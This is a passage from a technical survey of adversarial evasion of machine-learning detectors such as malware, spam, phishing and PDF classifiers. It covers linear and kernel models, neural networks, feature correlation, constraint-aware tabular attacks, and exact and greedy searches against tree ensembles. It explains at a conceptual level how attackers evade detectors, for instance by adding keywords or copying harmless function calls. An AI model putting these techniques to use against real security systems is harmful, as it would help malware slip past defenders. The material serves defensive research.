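All the non-linear costs in the table come from an approximate attack, which Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge guarantees only an upper bound on the evasion cost. A poor search therefore makes a non-linear model look more robust but does not affect the linear baseline.

Biggio and colleagues attacked PDF malware detectors with thresholds set for 0.5% false alarms. Adding 5 to 10 keywords to a file was almost always enough to evade the linear support vector machine (SVM). The RBF-SVM was somewhat harder to evade, and the neural networks seemed much harder. But the networks' scores were nearly flat far from the boundary, so for many files the gradient gave no direction to follow and the attack stopped almost immediately. When Biggio and colleagues added the term that pulls a file towards known harmless examples, evasion of the neural networks rose sharply, as it did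 for one of the RBF-SVMs. The same term made attacks on the linear model less efficient, because it diverted them from the direct route. Using the plain gradient attack on every model would therefore have greatly exaggerated the advantage of the neural networks.

A verifier tries to prove that no change within a given limit can flip the label. *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach* (Liu, Gu and Qin, 2023) presents one that rewrites a support vector machine as a small neural network and computes a lower bound on its score over all images within a chosen L-infinity distance of the original. If the bound is positive, the label is safe. Otherwise the label may still be safe, because the bound may be too loose. The paper compares this verifier with SAVer, from *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (2019), on images of digits and clothing.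 The two certified the same share of images for linear models, but the newer one certified more for non-linear kernels, so some images that SAVer failed to certify were in fact safe.

The true evasion cost of a non-linear model therefore lies between the lower bound that verifiers can prove and the upper bound that known attacks give. These bounds can be far apart, whereas for a linear model they are equal.

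### Redundancy matters more than curvature

The example of the permission and the call shows that the step from the second premise to the fourth can fail badly. The quadratic classifier separates the two classes perfectly, yet adding or removing either feature always changes the label. The same happens with any number of features under the parity rule, which labels an app malicious if it has an even number of them. Parity is as far from linear as a rule can be, because the effect of each feature depends on all the others, and knowing all but one gives no information about the label. Yet changing any single feature flips the label, so even an attacker who picks a feature at random succeeds on the first change.

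Linear rules, meanwhile, can be cheap or expensive to evade. Consider a malicious app that has all five FakeInstaller features and two rules for catching it:

- **All of five.** The rule flags an app only if all five features are present. One removal evades it.
- **Any of five.** The rule flags an app if at least one feature is present. The attacker has to remove all five.

Both rules are linear classifiers with a weight of 1 on every feature, although the first sounds like a detector that looks for a combination and the second like one that treats each feature separately. They differ only in the threshold, which is 5 for the first and 1 for the second. Evading a rule that requires at least k of the five features takes 6 − k removals. The number of removals depends on redundancy, meaning how much evidence the app contains beyond what the rule needs.

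Redundancy increases false alarms. Suppose each feature occurs independently in 2% of harmless apps. A rule that flags any app with at least one of the five features would flag 9.6% of harmless apps, which is unusable. Requiring at least three would flag about 0.008%, and the attacker would still have to remove three features.

Non-linearity can help the defender make evasion harder by reducing false alarms. Suppose malware needs either features A and B together or C and D together, while harmless apps often have other pairs, such as A with C. A non-linear rule can flag exactly the two dangerous pairs, but a linear rule cannot. If A and B together reach the linear rule's threshold, and so do C and D, the four weights add up to at least twice the threshold, so A with C or B with D must reach it too. The non-linear rule is more precise but no harder to evade. An app with all four features escapes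 it after two removals, one from each pair, whereas escaping the linear rule "any two of the four" takes three. Because the non-linear rule raises fewer false alarms, the defender can lower the threshold or use additional evidence, and evasion becomes harder only if they do.

### The linearity hypothesis

An argument from neural network research seems to favour non-linearity more strongly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear, not because they are extremely non-linear, as researchers had first suspected. In a linear classifier, such as the earlier one for threes and sevens, small shifts to many pixels add up to a large change in the score. They reasoned that the same should happen in neural networks, because designers build them from nearly linear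 parts to make them easier to train.

To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues designed an attack that treats the network as linear. It computes the gradient once and shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the error. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε at 0.25, the attack produced an error rate of 99.9% in a linear classifier and 89.4% in a neural network. The network's average confidence in its mistakes was 97.6%, compared with 79.3% for the linear classifier.

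"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that non-linear models can in principle resist evasion better than linear ones. Unlike a linear model, a network with a hidden layer can keep its output constant around each training example and still give different examples different labels. Ordinary training doesn't encourage this behaviour, but adversarial training does, by including attacked inputs among the training examples. It reduced one such network's error under a one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%.

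Later measurements contradict the hypothesis in its strict form. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents a method for finding every piece that a straight line crosses in a network made of many exactly linear pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur found many pieces between an image and its adversarial version, whereas the strict hypothesis predicts that both lie on the same piece. On one of their two image datasets, the line towards the adversarial image crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of length as a line in a random direction. Gradients along the line towards the adversarial image differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. The one-step attack evidently works even where the linear approximation is poor.

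This does not mean that curvature protects against evasion. Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attack had up to five times fewer linear pieces for the same change in input. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, reached a similar result by measuring the boundary itself. In networks that classify small photographs, adversarial training produced a flatter boundary than ordinary training did and moved it further from the images, which raised the evasion cost. The training method affected both distance and curvature much more than the network's design or accuracy did.

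A simple bound makes sense of this. If the slope of the score is never more than L between an input and the boundary, the score cannot fall faster than L per unit of change, so

evasion cost ≥ g(x) / L

where g(x) is the input's score above the threshold and L is measured in the dual norm, as in the linear formula. For a linear model the slope is the same everywhere, and the bound is exact. For present/absent features, L is the largest drop that any single flip can cause in any context. A non-linear model is expensive to evade if its score is high around malicious inputs and no small change lowers it quickly. Curvature can help produce such a score, but it can also produce a cliff, as in the parity rule. Single trees often have cliffs of this kind, since one test can send an input to a completely different leaf.

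No explanation of adversarial examples is generally accepted. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) describes the objection that linearity cannot be a sufficient cause, because some linear models are not sensitive to adversarial changes. The cost formula for linear classifiers supports this objection. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) still see no consensus, but they suspect superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features interfere with one another.

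### Kernel models that enclose a class

How an RBF-SVM treats unfamiliar samples depends on the sign of its constant b, which the distinction between linear and non-linear classifiers doesn't capture. Far from all the stored examples, every similarity in the model's score is close to zero, so only b remains. Russu (2017), in *Secure Machine Learning Against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, explains how this affects security. If b is negative, the model labels everything unfamiliar as legitimate, and the malicious class occupies an enclosed region. A positive b encloses the legitimate class instead, so the model flags anything unfamiliar as malicious.

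A toy model with two stored examples, one malicious and one harmless, shows the difference. The examples differ in ten present/absent features, each has an importance of 1, and γ is 0.1. The attacker starts from the malicious example and can either switch some of the ten features to match the harmless one or add irrelevant features that neither example has.

| Attacker's method | Changes needed if b = −0.2 | Changes needed if b = +0.2 |
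|---|---|---|
| Match the harmless example | 4 | 7 |
| Add irrelevant features | 12 | impossible |

When b is −0.2, the attacker can evade the model without imitating harmless apps. Adding twelve irrelevant features makes the malware unlike every stored example, and the model then labels it legitimate by default. When b is +0.2, this no longer works. The attacker has to imitate harmless apps, which may be impossible if the malware needs the features it would have to change. Adding irrelevant features doesn't help against a linear model, because they have a weight of zero and never change its score.

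Biggio and colleagues had already recommended enclosing the legitimate class, for instance by penalising a model for labelling empty regions as legitimate. They expected this to cause more false alarms, and it does in the toy model. An unusual but harmless app that differs from the stored harmless example in 20 features and from the malicious one in 30 scores −0.29 with the negative constant and +0.11 with the positive one. The model with the positive constant, which resists irrelevant additions, therefore flags this app as malicious.

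Enclosure also affects how to read the digit results. Fawzi and colleagues note that an RBF-SVM often assigns one class to small pockets of the input space and the other class to the rest. They average evasion costs over both classes, but in malware detection only the cost for malicious inputs matters, and it can be low even if the average is high.

Goodfellow and colleagues observed a related effect in RBF networks, whose units respond only near a central point. The one-step attack still caused an error rate of 55.4% on digits, but the network's average confidence in its mistakes was 1.2%, compared with an average of 60.6% on clean images. An ordinary neural network confidently classified random noise as a digit 98% of the time, while the RBF network never did. Low confidence protects a detector only if the detector flags low-confidence inputs. The error rate may also understate the RBF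 network's vulnerability, because an attack that assumes linearity is poorly suited to such a non-linear model. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried to train deeper networks of this kind, every one that was non-linear enough to resist the attack fitted even its training data badly.

Russu tested ways of tightening the enclosure on 10,000 PDF files, half for training and half for testing, with an attacker who could only add function calls. The models used the Laplacian kernel, which is similar to the RBF kernel but uses L1 distance. Russu recommends it for defending against attackers who change few features. Penalizing errors on malicious and legitimate files differently in training made the detector harder to evade at a false alarm rate of 1%. Giving the two classes different values of γ also helped, but less. Russu chose the settings partly by simulating attacks on some of the training data,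 so part of the improvement may be specific to that kind of attack.

A second design adds the enclosure to an existing detector. Russu combined a random forest with a one-class model, which learns only what harmless files look like, and trained another one-class model on their outputs. The attacker copied function calls from harmless files into malicious ones. The random forest alone became much less reliable as the attacker copied more calls, but the combination still detected most of the files because their mix of contents was unlike that of any normal file. On unaltered files, the combination was about as accurate as the forest. However, this attacker copied calls without regard to the detector, and one who tried to place files inside the enclosed region would be a harder test.

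## Three ways correlated features change the cost

The third premise of the argument is that malicious features occur together, and the fourth is that an attacker must therefore change more of them. Features can occur together for different reasons. They may be redundant, meaning that several carry the same evidence. They may covary within a class, so that a malicious input with an unusually high value for one feature tends to have a high value for another. Or they may depend on each other, so that changing one forces a change in another or produces an impossible record. The same pair of features can be related in all three ways, but each affects the evasion cost differently.

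### Redundancy and feature selection

Suppose five features are always present in malware and never in harmless apps. One linear classifier puts a weight of 1 on a single feature and ignores the rest, while another puts 0.2 on each of the five. With a threshold of 0.5, both label every unaltered app correctly. An attacker can evade the first, sparse classifier by removing the one feature it uses. Evading the second takes three removals, because the score is still 0.6 after two and falls to 0.4 after three.

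Both classifiers are equally accurate on unaltered data, so the training method determines which one is learned. An L2 penalty is lower for the spread-out weights, whose squares add up to 0.2 instead of 1, while an L1 penalty is the same for both. Feature selection, which discards features that add little to accuracy, would keep only one of the five. Engineers use it to save computing time and avoid fitting noise, but in this example it removes the protection that the spread-out weights provide.

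Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, proposed choosing features for security as well as accuracy. Their method looks for the set of features that maximises

G + λS

where G is the classifier's estimated accuracy, S is the average number of changes needed to evade it, and λ sets the importance of security. The method adds features one at a time to an empty set, or removes them one at a time from the full set. At each step it trains a classifier for every candidate and simulates attacks on it, which makes it much slower than ordinary feature selection.

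In a spam test, Zhang and colleagues compared this method with selecting features for accuracy alone. They trained linear support vector machines on 2,500 emails, using 100 to 400 words chosen from 500. Without an attack, the two methods caught similar amounts of spam at a false alarm rate of 1%. Under attack, the security-aware method always caught significantly more, whether the attacker knew the classifier or used a surrogate trained on 500 emails. But an attacker who knew which words the filter used could still evade it almost every time by changing up to 20 of them.

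Another experiment tested an RBF-SVM on PDF files, with an attacker who could add keywords but not remove them. Security-aware selection was better on average, but results varied so much between runs that few differences were statistically significant when the attacker had full knowledge. The method mostly kept keywords more common in malicious files. An attacker who can only add keywords cannot remove this evidence, so the improvement probably came more from the limits on the attacker than from redundancy.

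In the same study, Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation across 200 linear spam classifiers between the evenness of the weights and the number of changes needed for evasion, which casts further doubt on evenness as a measure of security. They suggest that the measure fails because it doesn't take the data into account. In the five-feature example, spreading the weights helps only because malware contains all five features at once. If each malicious app had just one of them, the attacker would never have more than one to remove.

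### Substituting one feature for another

Some features are interchangeable for the attacker, a problem Li and Vorobeychik examined in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014). A spammer can write "cash" instead of "money" or misspell a suspicious word, and a script can often do the same job with a different command. If feature selection has kept only one of two equivalent features, the attacker can switch to the other and remove the evidence without changing what the message or program does.

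The usual measure of an attacker's effort adds up the changes to all features, so it overstates the cost of swapping one feature for an equivalent. Li and Vorobeychik replaced it with a measure that gives these swaps a lower cost. They then simulated spammers who could send a limited number of test messages and would give up if the disguise cost too much. Allowing substitutions greatly reduced the cost of evasion, and the reduction grew with the number of equivalents for each word.

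Another experiment varied the number of words available to four classifiers: naive Bayes, a linear support vector machine (SVM), an RBF-SVM and a neural network. On the Enron email collection, the number of words that gave the lowest error tended to be higher under attack than without one. This was also true of the non-linear classifiers, so non-linearity did not remove the need for redundant features.

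One remedy is to merge equivalent words into a single feature that is present if any of them appears. This often outperformed two earlier methods designed for adversarial settings on the Enron emails, but it did relatively poorly on another spam collection. Li and Vorobeychik had more success with a classifier trained against the attacker's best response, which had the lowest error in all their comparisons. It used more features as the attacker's query limit rose, even though its L1 penalty favoured sparse weights.

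Measuring correlation may not reveal which features are interchangeable. Two equivalent words can be negatively correlated, because a spammer who has written one has less need for the other. A misspelling that never appears in the training data has no measurable correlation with anything. To merge such features, the defender has to know what they mean or do.

### Covariance within a class

The effect of covariance can be calculated exactly in a simple model. Suppose malicious inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around an average m, legitimate inputs follow a distribution of the same shape around −m, and the two classes are equally common. The covariance matrix S contains the variance of each feature within a class and the covariance of each pair. The most accurate classifier of any kind is then linear, with b = 0 and weights

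w = S⁻¹m

Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, use this standard result as their starting point. Multiplying by S⁻¹ gives more weight to combinations of features that vary little within a class. The classifier's accuracy and the L2 distance from a class average to the boundary are

accuracy = Φ(√(m·S⁻¹m))

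distance = m·S⁻¹m / ‖S⁻¹m‖

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t. The distance is the evasion cost of the average malicious input.

The table shows the results of these formulas for two features, each with a variance of 1. The last column gives the accuracy when an attacker can move every input by an L2 distance of up to 0.5.

| Average m | Correlation | Weights | Accuracy | Distance | Accuracy under attack |
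|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0 | (1, 0.5) | 87% | 1.12 | 73% |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.9 | (2.89, −2.11) | 91% | 0.51 | 52% |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (1, 1) | 92% | 1.41 | 82% |
| (1, 1) | 0.9 | (0.53, 0.53) | 85% | 1.41 | 75% |

When m = (1, 0.5), correlation makes the classifier more accurate but cuts the cost of evading it by more than half. The two features mostly rise and fall together, so the difference between them varies little within a class. That difference averages 0.5 for malicious inputs and −0.5 for legitimate ones. Because it varies so little, even this small gap is strong evidence of the class, and the optimal classifier relies on it heavily. But an attacker can close the gap with a small change. The second feature has a negative weight even though it is higher on average in malicious inputs, so the attacker can lower the score by raising it.

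When m = (1, 1), the difference between the features averages zero in both classes, so only their sum helps tell the classes apart. Correlation makes the sum noisier, which lowers accuracy without moving the boundary. The average malicious input is as far from the boundary as before, but more inputs lie close to it or on the wrong side, so accuracy under attack also falls.

The effect of correlation therefore depends on the direction of the difference between the class averages. In this model the distance cannot exceed the length of m, which is half the distance between the class averages. Fawzi and colleagues derived the same limit for linear classifiers. The distance reaches this limit only if w points in the same direction as m, which is always the case when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances. Adding correlation while keeping the variances equal therefore cannot increase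 the L2 distance. With two features, it leaves the distance unchanged if both separate the classes equally well, and reduces it otherwise.

Under L1, correlation can raise or lower the evasion cost. For m = (1, 0.5), the average malicious input has a cost of 1.25 when the features are uncorrelated, and a correlation of 0.9 lowers it to 0.64. A correlation of −0.9 raises it to 1.48, because the optimal weights become almost equal and the attacker no longer has one especially influential feature to change.

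### Fragile evidence in real data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, analysed a similar Gaussian model with any number of features. They measured vulnerability by how much an attacker could increase the model's loss, with a penalty on the L2 length of the change to the input. For a fixed total variance, vulnerability was lowest when the features were uncorrelated and had equal variances.

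They attribute this to a mismatch between two measures of distance. The classifier measures a change relative to how much the data normally vary in that direction, while the attacker's limit is the same in every direction. If the data hardly vary in some direction, a change that is small by the attacker's measure can be large by the classifier's. Training against attacks reduces the mismatch. In the Gaussian model, it makes the learned covariance more like that of uncorrelated features with equal variances, so the classifier relies less on directions with little variation.

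Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether such fragile evidence exists in real images. They slightly altered each training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, until a standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, and then relabelled it with that class. Nearly all the new labels would look wrong to a person. A new network trained on these images still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to classify unaltered images.

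This supports the conclusion from the Gaussian example that a classifier can be easy to evade because it uses real evidence, but it does not show that correlation between pixels is the cause. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function of the input, so a fragile feature could be much more complicated than the difference between two measurements.

### When the most robust classifier is linear

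When correlation makes the most accurate linear classifier easy to evade, a curved boundary does not help if the classes are Gaussian with the same covariance.

Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, proved this for uncorrelated features with equal variances. The attacker may move any input by an L2 distance of up to ε, where ε is less than the length of m. If the variances are 1 and a share π of inputs is malicious, the classifier with the fewest errors under attack flags an input x when

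(1 − ε/‖m‖) m·x > ½ ln((1 − π)/π)

This rule is linear, and no other classifier, including any neural network, does better. In the proof, an attack enlarges the region of misclassified inputs by ε in every direction. A region with a flat boundary gains the least probability from this expansion among all regions with the same initial probability under a Gaussian distribution. In one dimension, under certain conditions, a classifier close to the optimum must also have an almost linear decision rule.

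Dobriban and colleagues describe an earlier theorem that covers correlated features. If the two classes are equally common and have the same covariance, a linear classifier is optimal for any convex, symmetric limit on the attacker's changes, including L1, L2 and L-infinity limits.

For an L-infinity attacker, Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues give the optimal weights as

w = S⁻¹(m − εz)

where every entry of z lies between −1 and 1. The vector z represents the change that makes the two classes hardest to tell apart. The formula moves the class averages towards each other by that change and then applies the ordinary rule. With equally common classes, the result matches the most accurate classifier only under a strict condition. All features with a nonzero weight must have averages of the same size, at least ε, with signs that match their weights, and no other feature may have a larger average.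 The example with m = (1, 1) meets this condition for ε up to 1, but m = (1, 0.5) with a correlation of 0.9 does not. When the two classifiers differ, the loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs is at most proportional to ε² for small ε.

In the example with m = (1, 0.5) and a correlation of 0.9, the best weights against L2 changes of up to 0.5 are in a ratio of about 12 to 1, so the robust classifier almost ignores the second feature. Compared with the classifier that is most accurate without an attack, its accuracy falls from 91% to 83% without an attack but rises from 52% to 69% with one. Dropping the second feature altogether works almost as well, with accuracies of 84% and 69%. Discarding a correlated feature therefore makes evasion harder here, whereas it made evasion easier in the five-feature example.

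The definition of robustness in these theorems does not quite fit malware detection, because it counts attacks on both classes, and malware authors rarely want harmless apps to raise an alarm. Dobriban and colleagues plot a case in which 20% of inputs belong to the rarer class, m has length 1 and ε is 0.5. If the rarer class is malware, the most robust classifier detects 35% of it without an attack and 19% under attack, while the classifier that is optimal without attacks detects 62% and 42%. The robust classifier makes fewer errors overall when both classes are attacked, because it protects the more common legitimate inputs from being pushed across the boundary.

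The theorems also do not apply when the covariance differs between classes, as with the permission and the call that occur together only in malware. In such cases the correlation itself helps distinguish the classes, and the most accurate classifier generally has a curved decision boundary.

### Dependencies and impossible records

A dependency between features can make some combinations of values impossible, while covariance only describes which combinations are usual. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies of attacks on tabular data, such as loan applications and network records. If a table lists mortgage debt, credit card debt and total debt, an attacker who changes one must change another to keep the sum correct. Some features, such as a date of birth, cannot change at all. Dyrmishi and colleagues note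 that data-quality tools and human experts can often spot records that break such rules.

A record can also be possible but unusual, for instance if the reported income does not fit the applicant's job. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) calls this deviation and assesses it as a separate property of an attack, alongside the size of the change and the number of altered features.

Database researchers express many dependencies as denial constraints. A denial constraint is a list of conditions that cannot all hold at once, usually for a pair of records. For example, two addresses cannot have the same postcode and be in different countries:

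not (postcode of x = postcode of x′ and country of x ≠ country of x′)

This toy rule assumes that no two countries share a postcode. Fixing one record's values turns a constraint on pairs of records into a rule for a single record. In a bank marketing dataset, a customer with no earlier contacts must have "unknown" as the outcome of the previous campaign.

*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that takes such constraints into account. The attack first extracts them from the training data with a database tool, tolerating a small share of violations per constraint so that a few faulty records do not hide a useful rule. It then uses the gradient to find a change that fools the network, keeps numerical changes small relative to each feature's range, and tries to reduce the number of altered features. Finally, a logic solver adjusts some of the features until the record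 satisfies the constraints. This last step can undo the evasion, so an attack counts as successful only if the final record fools the network and satisfies every constraint in the chosen set.

The table shows the results for a neural network with five hidden layers on datasets about phishing websites, bank marketing and personal income. The last column gives the average number of features altered in successful attacks, before and after the solver's repairs.

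| Dataset | Fools the network, before repair | Also satisfies the constraints, before repair | Succeeds after repair | Features altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 94.0% | 47.4% | 58.5% | 2.1 → 3.1 |
| Bank | 78.1% | 16.0% | 27.3% | 2.9 → 4.1 |
| Income | 87.5% | 20.4% | 32.4% | 2.3 → 3.2 |

Many changes that fooled the network broke a constraint, and repairing them often restored the correct label. After repair, successful attacks changed about one more feature on average. This is direct evidence that dependencies can force an attacker to change more features, although the averages before and after repair cover different sets of records. A standard attack from image recognition did far worse because, although it fooled the network every time, no more than 5% of its records satisfied the constraints.

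The success rates are not exact measures of robustness. Their definition does not exclude records that the network misclassified before any attack, and its ordinary error rate was 5% to 14%. The search is also approximate. Sheatsley and colleagues had earlier concluded that constraints make models considerably more robust, because their attacks on the phishing data succeeded at most 60% of the time. Ben-Tov and colleagues reached 87.6% with the same type of constraint, so part of the apparent protection came from a weaker attack.

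Ben-Tov and colleagues attacked only neural networks, so their results cannot show whether dependencies protect non-linear models more than linear ones. In principle, dependencies can protect both, because a constraint removes options from the attacker whatever the classifier. It can raise the smallest change needed for evasion or leave it the same, but never lower it.

### When breaking a correlation harms the attacker

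Breaking a correlation harms the attacker only if the classifier, a separate validity check or the real object enforces it.

A linear classifier has no term that penalises an unusual combination of features. In the Gaussian example with m = (1, 0.5) and a correlation of 0.9, the smallest change that takes the malicious average past the classifier lowers the first feature from 1 to 0.58 and raises the second from 0.5 to 0.80. This change lowers the score even though the features normally rise and fall together. A non-linear classifier could flag inputs that fit neither class, as the models that enclose the legitimate class do, but this input is not unusual enough to stand out. When distance is adjusted for the correlation, 27% of the genuine inputs in each class lie farther from their class average than this input does.

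A validity check can reject records before or after classification, but it has to accept genuine exceptions. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested sets of constraints on the bank data by corrupting genuine records so that they broke one of four handwritten rules. A set of 5,000 constraints rejected 75% of the corrupted records and 12% of the genuine ones, while a set of 100 rejected only 7% and 1%. Replacing a similarly weak set with one of much higher quality reduced the attack's success rate from about 78% to 30%, but much of that protection would come with many false alarms. Exact rules, such as a check that a network flow's total bytes agree with its packet count and average packet size, avoid this problem.

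Some correlations hold in any real object, even if nothing checks for them. A web page cannot have only empty links and also have 20% of its links point to other sites, so an attacker who needs that combination cannot build the page. Ben-Tov and colleagues tried their attacks by hand on 11 real phishing pages and succeeded with up to about 55% of them. Adding the extracted constraints did not produce more workable pages than altering only a few features, because the constraints missed subtle relationships between different kinds of links.

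Dependencies between features can also make evasion easier, because one edit to a real object can change several features at once. In the five-feature example, the spread-out weights forced the attacker to remove three features separately. If a single piece of code produces all five features and the malware can work without it, the attacker can delete that code instead.

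## How tree ensembles are evaded

In a tree ensemble, the effect of one feature depends on the others. If this dependence made evasion harder, tree ensembles should be among the hardest models to evade. Security teams also use them to detect malware, phishing and online fraud, as Chen, Wang and colleagues note in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019). Yet when Kantchelian and colleagues studied the evasion of tree ensembles in 2016, they knew of only one earlier attack, a genetic algorithm that altered malicious PDF files.

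### A score made of steps

The leaves of a tree divide the space of possible inputs into boxes, and all inputs in a box get the same number. An ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees, so its score stays constant until the input crosses a threshold in at least one tree. The gradient is zero where the score is constant and doesn't exist where it jumps, so it can't show an attacker how to change the input. Estimating the gradient from the scores of slightly altered inputs usually fails too. If a feature has the value 0.70 and the nearest threshold is 0.65, lowering the feature by 0.01 leaves the score unchanged, and the attacker doesn't learn that the score would drop past 0.65.

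An attacker who knows the trees can search over leaves instead. The score depends only on which leaf the input reaches in each tree, so the attacker can look for a combination of leaves that flips the label and then compute the smallest change that reaches all of them. A hundred trees with 16 leaves each have about 10¹²⁰ combinations, although many are impossible, for instance because one leaf requires a feature below 0.3 and another requires the same feature above 0.5.

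### Exact search

Kantchelian and colleagues proved that this search is hard in the worst case by translating a logic problem, 3-SAT, into a tree ensemble. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has a form such as "A or not B or C". Each clause becomes a small tree that tests its three variables. The tree outputs −m if the input makes the clause false, where m is the number of clauses, and 1 otherwise. A single false clause makes the total negative, so the score is positive only if the input satisfies every clause.

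Finding an input with a positive score in a tree ensemble is NP-complete, even if the attacker doesn't care how large the change is. A fast method that worked on any ensemble would also solve 3-SAT and every other problem in the class NP quickly, which most computer scientists consider impossible. But the proof uses specially constructed ensembles, and those that ordinary training produces may be easier to search.

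Kantchelian and colleagues gave their mixed-integer program to a general-purpose solver. The program has a predicate variable for each distinct test, which equals 1 if the altered input satisfies the test and 0 otherwise. It also has a leaf variable for each leaf, which equals 1 if the input ends up there. Their toy example has one tree and two numerical features, x₀ and x₁. The tree first tests x₀ < 2. If that is true, it tests x₀ < 1, which leads to a leaf worth −2 if true (l₁) and 1 if false (l₂). If x₀ < 2 is false, it tests x₁ < 1, which leads to a leaf worth −1 if true (l₃) and 2 if false (l₄).

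The original input is (0, 3), which scores −2, and the attacker wants a score of at least zero. With p₀, p₁ and p₂ standing for the tests x₀ < 2, x₀ < 1 and x₁ < 1, the program for the L2 distance is:

| Part of the program | Purpose |
|---|---|
| minimise 4 − 3p₀ − p₁ + 4p₂ | squared distance from (0, 3) |
| p₁ ≤ p₀ | a value below 1 is also below 2 |
| l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ = 1 | the input reaches exactly one leaf |
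| l₁ + l₂ = p₀ = 1 − (l₃ + l₄) | the first test selects one half of the tree |
| l₁ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1 − l₂ | the second test selects l₁ or l₂ |
| l₃ ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 − l₄ | the third test selects l₃ or l₄ |
| −2l₁ + l₂ − l₃ + 2l₄ ≥ 0 | the label flips |

For the original input, p₀ and p₁ are 1 and p₂ is 0, so the distance is zero. Raising x₀ from 0 to 1 changes p₁ to 0 and activates the leaf with value 1, at a squared distance of 1. Raising x₀ to 2 activates the leaf with value 2, which also flips the label, but at a squared distance of 4. Under L0, the two solutions tie because both change only x₀.

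Checking each leaf would be quicker for one tree, but the program becomes useful with hundreds of trees because its size grows only in proportion to the size of the model. It can also include dependencies between features. For example, if exactly one of K present/absent features must be present, a single equation requires K − 1 of them to be absent.

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, applied the same program to six datasets. They found that solving time increased roughly exponentially with both the depth and the number of trees, and that random forests took about ten times as long as boosted trees. The worst-case result does not apply to a single tree or to boosted stumps, which are trees with only one test each. Fast exact methods exist for both.

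### Faster searches and what they miss

For large models, Kantchelian and colleagues also designed a greedy search that minimises the number of altered features. At each step it makes the single-feature change that moves the score furthest, and it stops when the label flips. To find that change, it goes through each tree once and records which leaves the input could reach if only one feature changed, skipping any branch that would require changing a second. This avoids rerunning the whole ensemble for each threshold, which testing every change separately would require.

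Changing one feature at a time can fail because a leaf often depends on several features. If the score drops only when two features both cross their thresholds, changing either one alone doesn't lower it. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) avoids this problem with an attack that starts from an input that already has the wrong label and moves it back towards the original. Each step switches one tree to a different leaf that is compatible with the leaves of all the other trees, which can change several features at once. On boosted trees trained on handwritten digits, the average L2 change was 0.108, compared with 0.229 for a version that changed one feature at a time. The weaker search would therefore have made the same model look about twice as robust.

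They also compared their attack with the exact minimum and with three black-box attacks, using a model with 200 trees for each of the ten digits:

| Search | L-infinity change, relative to the minimum | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Exact program | 1 | 375 |
| Leaf switching | 2.07 | 0.24 |
| Cube | 4 | 4.42 |
| HopSkipJump | 8.36 | 1.8 |
| SignOPT | 13.93 | 3.7 |

Leaf switching was about 1,600 times faster than the exact program, but the changes it found were twice as large as necessary. SignOPT overestimated the size of the change needed for evasion by a factor of about fourteen.

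### Seven models on one task

The exact search allowed Kantchelian and colleagues to compare tree ensembles with other models without depending on how well an attack worked. They trained seven models to distinguish handwritten twos from sixes in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, using 11,876 training images and 1,990 test images of 784 pixels each. They tuned each model to minimize errors on the test images, then took 100 images that all seven had classified correctly and looked for the smallest change to each image that would evade each model.

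| Model | Test error | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, L1 penalty | 1.5% | exact |
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | 1.5% | exact |
| Boosted trees (1,000 trees) | 0.25% | exact |
| Random forest (80 trees) | 0.20% | exact |
| Convex polytope machine | 0.20% | exact |
| Neural network (three hidden layers) | 0.25% | best effort |
| RBF-SVM | 0.25% | best effort |

The convex polytope machine computes thirty linear scores for each digit and compares the two digits' highest scores. This makes it non-linear but simple enough for exact search.

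Boosted trees and random forests made about a sixth as many errors as the linear models, but they were the least robust under all four measures of change. Under L1 and L2, negligible changes were enough to evade them. The RBF-SVM appeared hardest to evade, and the neural network and the convex polytope machine were about equally robust. Of the two linear models, the one with the L1 penalty was clearly easier to evade because it concentrated its weight on fewer pixels.

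The searches for the RBF-SVM and the neural network followed gradients or changed one pixel at a time, so they give only upper bounds on the smallest change needed for evasion, and the rankings of these two models are less certain. For the trees and the linear models, the smallest change was computed exactly, so the trees were easier to evade than the linear models on this task. The trees were also easier to evade than the convex polytope machine, so non-linearity alone does not explain their weakness. Kantchelian and colleagues contrast their result with the linearity hypothesis of Goodfellow and colleagues, because boosted trees are extremely non-linear and were even easier to evade than the neural network.

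### Many trees, one threshold

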